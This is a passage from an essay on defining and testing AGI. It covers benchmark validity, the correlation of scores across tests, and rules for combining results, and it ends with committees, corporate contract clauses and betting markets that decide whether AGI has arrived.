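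Critics can also object that these are still fixed tests, so developers can train for a particular edition. This is true, and the ARC series shows how quickly it can happen. The first lasted about five years, the second was the newest version for one year, and a model nearly saturated the third within six months.

A definition based on a theory of ability remains usable when a test of that ability wears out. When Chollet and colleagues found signs that models knew the ARC format, they could explain the problem, because the benchmark was supposed to require new learning and now partly rewarded practice. They also knew what a replacement needed. The Metaculus question mentions only the SAT and not the ability behind it, so it provided no basis for a similar repair when SAT papers turned up all over the internet.

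This approach works only if the target stays fixed, and it is not clear that ARC's has. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is close to what Chollet wrote in 2019. But it also describes the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and people, and calls this gap a moving target by definition. If ARC's designers always choose tasks that current models fail, low scores on a new version partly result from that choice. Such scores show that a gap exists somewhere, but not how large it is across everything people can learn.

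Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This idea is clear but awkward to test, because a failure to find such tasks may only mean that nobody has tried the right kinds. The best models' high scores on Kelly and colleagues' exam suggest that such tasks are already getting harder to find among short written and visual questions. Tasks that involve months of work or a physical body are much less explored.

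ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build better AI. Very few ordinary people can do either. A benchmark for these abilities could be valuable, but it would no longer consist of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and a system that failed it might still be able to learn everything that most people can. To call it the next measure of the same gap, its makers would have to show that it tests the same ability as the games. They could, for example, give both tests to the same people and models and check whether those who learn the games quickly also do well on the new tasks.

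## Using several measures at once

When two tests rank the same people and models in much the same order, they may well measure the same ability. Such evidence matters for AGI because one test is unlikely to be enough. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says the "general" in the name probably means there will never be a single test.

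A driving test, an accident record and an instructor's opinion can each be misleading about how safely someone drives. The candidate may know the examiner's route, may have avoided accidents by hardly ever driving, or may be related to the instructor. But these errors have different causes, so they are unlikely to all occur at once. If all three results are good, the most likely explanation is that the candidate drives safely.

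The philosopher William Wimsatt used the word "robustness" for this kind of agreement between independent methods. In a 1981 essay, he treated it as a sign that something is real and not just a product of one method. He also warned that methods can look independent when they share a source of error.

### Five tests and one leak

Suppose a system that isn't general has a 30% chance of passing each of five tests. If the results are independent, it passes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Now suppose one cause, such as a leak of every test's questions, decides all five results. The system then passes either all the tests or none, so it passes all five 30% of the time, and four of the tests add no information.

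A shared cause of false passes can greatly increase the number of systems that wrongly pass every test, even if it affects only a few of them. Suppose 10% of the systems that aren't general have trained on material that lets them pass every test, and the rest pass each test independently 22% of the time. The false-pass rate for each test is still 30%, but about 10% of these systems now pass all five, roughly 40 times as many as with independent errors. Adding five more tests that the same material covers would leave the figure at 10%, while adding one test that it doesn't cover, with a false-pass rate of 30%, would reduce the figure to 3%.

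In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) hopes that many flawed benchmarks for mathematical reasoning can together give a good estimate, because of the law of large numbers. This works for errors that vary from one benchmark to the next, such as wrong answer keys, but not for an error that raises every score. Reynolds notes that shared data, or models with a common ancestor, can make evidence look more independent than it is. He recommends repeating a result with a new family of tasks, with another line of models, or at another place or time.

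### Campbell and Fiske's comparison

Two tests can also agree because they share a format. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed detecting this by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations.

For example, a researcher could measure planning and memory in 50 AI models, using a multiple-choice exam for each ability and a practical session that a judge rates. Convergent validity requires the two measures of planning to agree even though their methods differ. Discriminant validity requires them to agree with each other more than they agree with the measures of memory, including the memory exam, which shares a method with the planning exam. These invented correlations show a good result and a bad one:

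| Pair of measures | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning exam and planning session | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Planning exam and memory exam | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Planning exam and memory session | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the bad result, models that do well on one exam do well on the other, whatever the subject. The exams seem to measure skill at multiple-choice questions more than planning or memory. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that the full matrix also includes each measure's reliability, or how consistent it is with itself. Without those figures, a low correlation might only mean that one of the tests is noisy.

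Generality is an awkward trait to put in such a matrix. If a general ability exists, it should help with both planning and memory, so we would expect some correlation between them. A measure of generality should still be distinct from measures of other traits. For instance, it should correlate more strongly with other measures of generality than with practice at exams or fluent writing.

### A study of 56 benchmarks

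In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach and tested 53 models on 56 existing benchmarks. Seventeen concern capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 concern safety, such as social bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what their makers say they measure, ranked the models on each one, and compared the rankings. They left out eight benchmarks, four because the best models scored too close to the middling ones and four because the scores depended too much on how the models formatted their answers.

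Capability benchmarks with the same label gave similar rankings, which is good evidence of convergence. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another. Only summarisation gave rankings that differed from those for the other capabilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label, however, often agreed weakly or even gave opposite rankings. A word like "bias" may cover several different things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are bad.

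The researchers checked these results on individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the graded answers and tried to predict which were right, once with a single ability score for each model and once with a separate score for each benchmark. They graded the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they paired a reasoning benchmark with a knowledge benchmark, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 on average. The improvement was slightly larger for two reasoning benchmarks, at 0.016, so they found no evidence in the individual questions that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities.

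The method can distinguish two properties when they differ enough. Some safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it refuses harmless ones. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, separate scores improved the predictions by 0.062. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, as we would expect if some models are more cautious than others.

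A shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers that a language model grades. In a regression that predicted how well two benchmarks agree, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks with and without a language model as judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer helped predict agreement. The benchmarks don't cover every combination of format and concept, so the regression can't separate the two completely. Still, an AGI battery that relies on one format, or on one language model to grade everything, risks the bad result in the table above.

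Some benchmarks seem to be mislabeled. One question in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

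*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reached the same conclusion about BBQ. It analysed more than 34,000 questions and 100 models with a program that had no information about each benchmark's purpose. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with the program's estimate of general reasoning and at −0.06 with its estimate of safety. Two teams reached the finding about BBQ with different statistical methods, so it is fairly robust.

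These results weaken the case for AGI batteries that count knowledge, reasoning and comprehension as three separate successes. The rankings overlap so much that a system that passes in one area is much more likely to pass in the others. But the overlap could also support using the battery, if a general ability causes it.

### One dominant factor

Researchers have looked for such an ability with factor analysis. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests. The correlations between tests, on which factor analysis depends, averaged 0.73, and one general factor accounted for about 66% of the differences in scores. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors.

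Newer studies mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks, and concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number and finds that this number predicts benchmark scores well. It also mentions a second pattern, "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics and was common in Anthropic's Claude models.

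In people, the largest component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The figures for AI are larger, but this may simply reflect a wider range of test takers, so it does not show that models have more general intelligence than people. Among children aged 4 to 16, for example, scores in vocabulary, arithmetic and long jump will correlate strongly, because older children do better at all three. Within a single school year, vocabulary and long jump may hardly correlate at all.

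For AI models, size and release date play the part of age. Newer and larger models tend to do better on every benchmark, so researchers have tried to remove these effects:

| Study | Data | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 19 kinds of task from one collection | Average correlation of 0.64 | 0.48 after removing model size |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Largest component has 90% of the variance | 77% after removing the trend over time |
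| Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?* | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | Largest factor has 74.5% of the shared variance | 59.6% after removing release date |

Zhu used public scores from July 2026 and counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. The drop of 14.9 points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so there may have been no drop. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also finds that the largest component shrank from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That comparison covers eight earlier models and four later ones, too few to establish a trend.

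The size of the factor also depends on choices in the analysis. Kearns first assumed that each step up in ability adds the same number of points to a score, and found a factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. With an S-shaped curve, on which scores level off near the top and bottom, this factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The split appeared even when the model left out size. The number of factors also depends on the rule for how many to keep. Zhu found a single factor, but cites a study that used a looser rule and found eight among 44 benchmarks.

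### General ability, scale or shared training data

After all these adjustments, models that do well on one benchmark still tend to do well on others, so size and date alone don't seem to explain the common factor. But adjusting for them may remove too much. Older children really are more able, and larger models may be too. As Zhu points out, the part of the scores that follows release date includes real progress. The adjusted figures show only whether some models do better across benchmarks than others of about the same size or date.

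Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which contain law, chemistry and programming. A model that has learned more from this text will do better in all three subjects, even if it has no special ability to learn a fourth. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes this possibility from a shared mechanism, such as a learning method that works in many fields. Ilić and Gignac thought their factor was closer to achievement than to intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little sign of reasoning with unfamiliar material.

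Published scores can't show whether the general factor measures the ability to learn or the amount of training data, because the two usually grow together. Researchers could separate them by training several models without any chemistry, giving each the same short chemistry textbook, and testing whether the models with the highest general scores learn the most from it. If they did, the factor would measure something like the ability to learn quickly. If not, it would be closer to a measure of how much data a model was trained on.

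Some specialisation exists beneath the common factor, but it is easy to overstate. When five tests contribute about equally to a component, subtracting it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whatever the models are like. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* subtracts the largest component from five benchmarks, finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and interprets this as a sign of specialisation. But the ten correlations average −0.24, which is close to that forced value.

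*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) avoids the problem by estimating general capability from a separate set of nine benchmarks. It finds that general capability accounts for about half of the agreement between benchmarks for physical AI, the kind of AI that robots need. Scores on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about videos, and BLINK, which tests perception across several images, had almost no correlation overall (0.002), but among models of equal general capability the correlation was −0.363. This is better evidence of a trade-off, because the method doesn't produce negative correlations automatically.

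Zhu's study also bears on economic definitions of AGI. Four of its 12 benchmarks, including a set of professional tasks called GDPval, imitate paid work or the use of software tools. These four did not form a factor of their own, so they may measure much the same thing as academic tests. But when Zhu predicted each economic score from the other benchmarks, three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for one overall average. This advantage disappeared with another family of prediction methods. For now, how models rank on exams is a good guide to how they rank on simulated work.

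### Agreement in rank and disagreement in level

A strong correlation between two tests doesn't mean that a system will pass both. Suppose three models score 95, 90 and 85 in mathematics and 40, 35 and 30 in office work. The correlation is perfect, but with a pass mark of 80, every model passes mathematics and fails office work. A definition of AGI has to classify individual systems, so it depends on their scores as well as their rankings.

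GPT-6 Astra's scores vary widely across benchmarks. The AGI Society lists scores that OpenAI reported when the model was released, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Its ARC-AGI-3 score depended on the harness.

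Percentages on different benchmarks have no common unit, so the jagged profile these scores suggest may not be real. A score of 41.4% could be worse than a beginner's or better than most professionals', depending on how hard the tasks are. To learn whether Astra's automation skills lag behind its mathematics, somebody would have to compare it with a sample of people on both tests, as Google DeepMind's team proposed.

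The Society's comparison also covers older proposals, such as the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain from the system's design. For that test too, the Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Results from several models can't converge on a conclusion about Astra, because some of them come from other models.

Different wordings of a question can produce even larger disagreements than different tests. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

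The dates are outdated, but the 69-year gap is still a warning. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, it is mostly an effect of the method. Respondents might defend the gap by saying that a job combines many tasks, and that success at each one separately doesn't guarantee success at the whole. That is a good reason to test whole jobs, but it doesn't fully explain the gap, because combining the tasks is also part of the worker's job and "every task" should include it.

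### Rules for combining results

Once several results are available, somebody has to decide how they add up. Suppose that a general system has a 90% chance of passing each of five tests and a narrow system has a 30% chance. Three possible rules have these error rates:

| Rule | General system fails, independent results | Narrow system passes, independent results | Narrow system passes, one shared cause |
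|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all five | 41% | 0.24% | 30% |
| Pass at least four | 8% | 3% | 30% |
| Pass any one | 0.001% | 83% | 30% |

Requiring a system to pass every test works well for excluding narrow systems, but one test with a faulty answer key, or one that needs a robot arm, can also exclude a system that most people would consider general. The Metaculus questions use this rule, which is one reason they are still open.

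If passing any one of several tests is enough to count as AGI, developers have a reason to aim for the easiest one. Few people would propose this rule openly, but a company that announces AGI after one spectacular result is using it in practice.

A threshold such as four out of five tolerates one bad test, and if the tests' errors are independent, it balances wrongly passing systems against wrongly failing them well. However, it lets a system make up for any missing ability with any other, so the forgetful expert could fail the only test of long-term memory and still pass. Closely related tests also get too much weight. If three of the five are multiple-choice exams, a system that is good at such exams needs to pass only one other test. Counting each group of related tests as one test would reduce this problem, though someone would have to decide which tests are related.

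A profile lists the results separately, without an overall verdict. Reynolds favours this approach for mixed evidence because a combined score can hide a failure that matters for a particular use. But a profile can't settle a bet, and readers who want an answer will apply their own rule, perhaps by quoting only the best result.

### Eight tasks out of ten

The bet between Marcus and Brundage, which they agreed in December 2024, uses a threshold. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The tasks fall into three groups:

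- Four are things an ordinary adult might do: follow a new film, understand a new novel, write short biographies without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Two need an expert: write sound legal briefs, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

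The bet avoids some problems of the forecasting questions. Using ten completely separate systems doesn't count, though developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree. The judges may also credit a task no one has attempted if they think AI could do it at a reasonable cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task without commercial value therefore needn't delay the result, but the result depends more on the judges' opinions.

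At the last counts, AI still seemed far from doing eight of the ten tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps do the reading task by the end of 2025, but not any four of the ten. Marcus, who is a party to the bet, said in September 2026 that Astra could do only one or two, according to an unsigned summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*.

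Progress in mathematics has probably improved Brundage's chances since then. A computer could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise its proposed Navier–Stokes proof. But the revised terms for the proof task require success on all 20 papers from different areas, which tests consistency as well as skill. The Riemann proof could also support a claim to a Nobel-calibre discovery, although a mathematician guided that work and the bet allows little or no human involvement.

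The pass mark of eight tasks out of ten is strict. A system that does all the ordinary and expert tasks has six passes, so it needs two more from the last group. Even if it can do the proofs, it has to write a prize-worthy book or screenplay or make a great discovery. Very few people could do any of these, and perhaps nobody could do eight of the ten. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence more than AGI.

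The objection is fair if failing the test is supposed to show that a system isn't general. But Marcus and Brundage claim only that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality, and a hard test can provide that. However, the passes would be weaker evidence than if the tasks were independent, because following a film and understanding a novel need similar skills, as do writing a great book and a great screenplay. None of the ten tasks involves physical work, which Marcus and Brundage excluded so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in robotics.

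### Choosing the tests in the first place

Choosing which tests to compare already seems to require a concept of AGI. A person who thinks general intelligence is mainly academic will collect exams, find that their results agree, and conclude that the exams measure general intelligence.

Ai2's results give this objection some support. Its program found two main dimensions, reasoning and safety, without being given information about which benchmarks belonged together. This isn't surprising, because six of the 16 benchmarks tested reasoning and the other ten came from a safety collection. Ai2 says that another mix of benchmarks could produce other dimensions. A collection with no tests of long-term memory can't produce a memory dimension, however important memory is.

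But the first choice doesn't determine every result. Researchers grouped BBQ with the bias benchmarks, then found that it behaves like a reasoning benchmark. In Chang's history of the thermometer, people likewise used touch to choose their first instruments and later used the instruments to correct touch. Researchers can also state in advance what would count against their grouping, as Zhu did by predicting that the economic benchmarks would form a separate factor. Zhu reported that they did not.

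Correlations are less useful for choosing the tests if generality is a total rather than a cause. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that need not rise and fall together. Doctors include each sign because it matters for the baby's health. Similarly, someone who defines AGI by paid work should include office tasks because people get paid to do them, whether or not scores on them correlate with mathematics scores. A low correlation would be a reason to keep both tests, since neither result could replace the other. The people who want to use the term have to decide whether AGI must include physical work or projects that last for months, because they can't work that out from patterns in the scores.

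## Leaving the decision to experts, committees or companies

A definition of AGI can name judges instead of tests. When someone claims to have built AGI, the judges review whatever evidence exists at the time, and the system counts as AGI if they say it does.

Judges can follow the purpose of a definition when its wording fails. A driving examiner doesn't fail a candidate for crossing a solid white line to get round a fallen tree, even if the marking scheme has no exception for it. A judge with discretion could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in place of the SAT score that Metaculus' "weakly general" question requires.

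A judge can also refuse to credit an absurd result. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. The scoring rule counted these as passes, but nobody watching would have thought the agents could book a flight.

Judges can also invent tests that the system has never seen, which are harder for a developer to train a model for than a published exam. But this freedom makes the verdict depend on the judges.

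### A committee of three

If people dispute whether a system meets the criteria of the "weakly general" question, a committee decides by majority vote. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses.

A majority vote of three judges can be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, or about 94% with five such judges.

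The gain disappears if the same misconception causes every error, because the judges are then always right or wrong together and the majority is right 80% of the time, like a single judge. If one misconception instead misleads all the judges in 10% of cases and their other errors are independent, the majority of three judges is right about 87% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise that figure above 90%.

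Shared misconceptions are a danger when experts vote on AGI. The experts who created the Winograd Schema Challenge agreed that a machine would need common sense to pass it, so a vote among them in 2011 would have been unanimous and wrong. If an author picks two colleagues with the same view of intelligence, their votes add little to the author's own opinion.

The calculation also assumes that each judge is right more often than not. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. Nobody knows how accurately experts would identify the first general AI, because they have had no earlier cases to practise on.

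### Voting on the parts or on the whole

Even three careful judges with an agreed definition can get different results from different ways of voting. Suppose they agree that AGI requires both wide competence and the ability to learn new skills, and reach these views about a system:

| Judge | Wide competence? | Learns new skills? | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
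| C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The system is not AGI if the judges vote on the verdict, but it is if they vote on each requirement and apply the definition to the results. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox because it arises in courts with several judges. It could easily arise with the Metaculus questions, which each have at least four requirements. Someone who sets up a committee can avoid a later argument by stating beforehand whether it will vote on the verdict or on each requirement.

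### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a contract worth billions of dollars depended on who would decide that AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the contract's AGI clause from 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. Microsoft could sell products based on OpenAI's technology but would lose its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but Willison remarks that a contract needs something more concrete.

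The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Accounts differ on how this threshold related to a declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had done so, while the Chinese site Huxiu describes the profit figure as an additional trigger.

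Profit is a poor measure of generality. A company might make $100 billion from a narrow system that picks advertisements, and earn nothing from a general system that it gave away. The threshold fit the contract's purpose, since it protected the investors' returns. But it still required judgement, because the reported wording concerned the *ability* to generate the profits, which somebody would have had to estimate before the money came in.

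The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several things depended on the ruling:

- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
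- Microsoft's exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service would last until AGI.

However, Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, so a ruling that OpenAI had built AGI would no longer end all of Microsoft's rights. A panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI rule on its own claim, but the announcement did not say who the members would be, how they would be chosen or what criteria they would use. The panel's job was to check a declaration, and the announcement did not say what would happen if OpenAI had built AGI and chose not to declare it.

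In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later they replaced the arrangement with one based on fixed dates. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) doesn't mention AGI. Under the new terms, Microsoft's licence continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman later confirmed this.

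The companies no longer tie the payments to what the technology can do. They use a date, 2030, which neither can dispute and which no panel has to confirm. OpenAI's stated reasons were simplicity and certainty, and there may have been other commercial reasons, so the change doesn't prove that a panel would have failed. But it suggests that two companies with excellent access to the evidence preferred not to depend on a ruling about AGI.

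### Searching for an ordinary task that the system fails

Other proposals give judges a more definite job. Shane Legg uses the term "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He proposes that testers search for an ordinary cognitive task that the system fails. If they find one, the system doesn't qualify, and if they find none after a determined search, it is reasonable to call the system a Minimal AGI. Chollet's criterion, that no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI, works in much the same way.

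The method makes good use of judges, because they can look wherever they suspect a weakness. Toby Walsh was confident that such a search would succeed with Astra, telling Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

When testers find no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how many tasks they tried. If a system fails 1% of ordinary tasks and testers choose tasks at random, they have a 37% chance of finding no failure in 100 tasks and a 5% chance of finding none in 300. Testers who know where models tend to go wrong should need fewer tasks to find a failure. But a team of computer scientists may never think to test some ordinary tasks, such as settling a quarrel between two siblings or planning the seating at a wedding.

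Taken literally, the rule is also too strict. A person who makes a mistake on 2% of easy tasks would almost certainly fail at least one of 300, so hardly anyone would count as generally intelligent. Testers therefore have to repeat a failed task, vary its details, and check that ordinary people reliably succeed at it.

They also have to decide what counts as a failure. The economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. He told Roytburg that it did the job, but that he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours". Whether testers would record this as a success or a failure depends on whether they count the time he spent supervising.

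### Ng's test of several days' work

The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The test subject, an AI or a skilled professional, uses a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs an experience that lasts several days and doesn't reveal it beforehand. The subject might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

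Ng, like other critics of fixed tests, objects that developers tune their models to the tests and that the tests cover too little. Turing's original game lets the judge ask anything, but it rewards imitating a human. Ng writes that a program in the Loebner Prize had to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges. Doing a job well is closer than imitation to what the public expects of AGI.

The test's length is an advantage. The forgetful expert, which remembers nothing once a session ends, might pass an exam in every subject but would have trouble on its second day at the call centre. The quick learner could use the training period to learn skills it lacked.

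Passing a test on one job is weak evidence of generality, though. A system that can do 70% of all remote jobs has a 70% chance of passing if the judge picks one at random. If ten judges each pick a job independently and the system must pass all ten tests, its chance falls to about 3%, while a system that can do 98% of jobs still has an 82% chance. Ten tests of several days each, with professionals for comparison, would be expensive, but a company that wanted to prove its claim could afford them.

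The result of a comparison with one professional also depends heavily on who is chosen, because an AI exactly as good as the average call-centre operator will lose to about half of them. The test can't measure ability at physical tasks, since all the work is done through a computer.

### When the company decides

In the extreme case of expert judgement, one person who works for the company that built the system decides without stated criteria. OpenAI's briefing on 3 September 2026 came close to this. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report that Siegler quotes, and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He suggested that people might look back and date AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model. Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Brockman made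 his remark about a "spiritual concept" in answer to a reporter who asked whether this was a formal declaration.

OpenAI's leaders didn't agree among themselves either. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) reports that about a week before the briefing, chief executive Sam Altman told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. It also reports that chief research officer Mark Chen said at around the same time that the company was 80% of the way to AGI. All three leaders knew the company's systems far better than any outsider, so better evidence alone wouldn't have produced agreement.

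On 6 September, Huang posted that AGI had arrived and that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. He had deleted an earlier post that put the number at 300,000. By Roytburg's count, it was the third time Huang had declared AGI. The post didn't mention the billion-dollar company that had been his test in March. According to Forrester, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

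### Betting on an announcement

Betting sites use company announcements as an operational definition of AGI. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives the Polymarket rule as it stood in May 2026. The answer is yes if OpenAI or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)" by 31 December 2026. The main source is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts. If the sources are ambiguous, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer.

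A similar market on the rival site Kalshi has a narrower rule. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the market resolves to yes if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has "attained AGI", and OpenAI is the only source used to decide this.

These rules avoid defining AGI by relying only on what OpenAI says. Brockman's words are a hard case, even though a company's statements should be easy to observe. He is an official representative, said he believed the company had reached AGI, and welcomed reporters to the AGI era. But he expressed a personal belief, left the decision to users, and passed up an invitation to make a formal declaration. On the wording alone, "no" seems the better answer, because an announcement that a company has created something is more than an executive's opinion that it probably has.

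Press reports support the opposite conclusion. Constantin's article carried a headline that Brockman "says AGI has arrived", and Franzen reported that OpenAI itself said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. Someone who relied on the headlines could reasonably find a consensus for yes, while someone who accepted only OpenAI's own statements could find for no. The two sites could reach opposite results without either breaking its rules.

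Prices on such markets are forecasts of corporate behaviour. In May 2026 Polymarket's traders gave OpenAI a 14% chance of announcing AGI by the end of the year. In the previous year's edition, which had the same rule, "yes" was worth a tenth of a cent in late trades listed by Struct. Under the October 2025 agreement, a declaration would have gone to an expert panel and could have ended payments to Microsoft. Under the new contract of April 2026, a declaration has no such effect, so OpenAI can announce AGI more freely. A trader who noticed this had a reason to raise the estimate even if OpenAI's technology had not changed.

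### One halftime show, two rulings

Kalshi and Polymarket have already settled bets on the same event differently, as Cohen (2026) describes in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo*. Kalshi had taken more than $47 million in bets on who would perform at the February 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, and Polymarket had taken more than $10 million. The rapper Cardi B appeared on stage and danced, but it wasn't clear whether she was singing.

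Kalshi found it ambiguous whether this was a "performance" and settled at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for each "yes" contract and 74 cents for each "no". Polymarket initially ruled that she had performed, which some users disputed. Someone with 100 "yes" contracts would have received $26 on Kalshi and, if the first ruling stood, $100 on Polymarket. One Kalshi trader complained to the federal regulator and asked for $3,700.

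Millions of people had watched the show, so the sites had the same facts. They disagreed about what "perform" means, though it is a much more familiar word than "AGI", and about what to do in a doubtful case. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that traders have a slang term for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses the bet on a technicality of the rules.

### Rulings on 32 milestones

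Judges also change their minds. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python code or winning at poker. In February 2023 a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, judged which of these tasks AI could already do. The researcher's final count was 10, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The researcher was this uncertain about what AI had already achieved, on tasks far better defined than general intelligence.

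Some of it came from the survey's wording. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Outsiders can't observe what a laboratory could achieve, so the reviewer counted only what laboratories had publicly done, and admitted that this probably made the total too low.

The reviewer reversed two rulings after a reader questioned them:

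- The StarCraft task required AI to beat the best human players of the video game at least half the time. The reviewer had first ruled yes. AI had beaten professionals that often, but the reviewer decided that "the best" should mean the very best, and changed the ruling to no.
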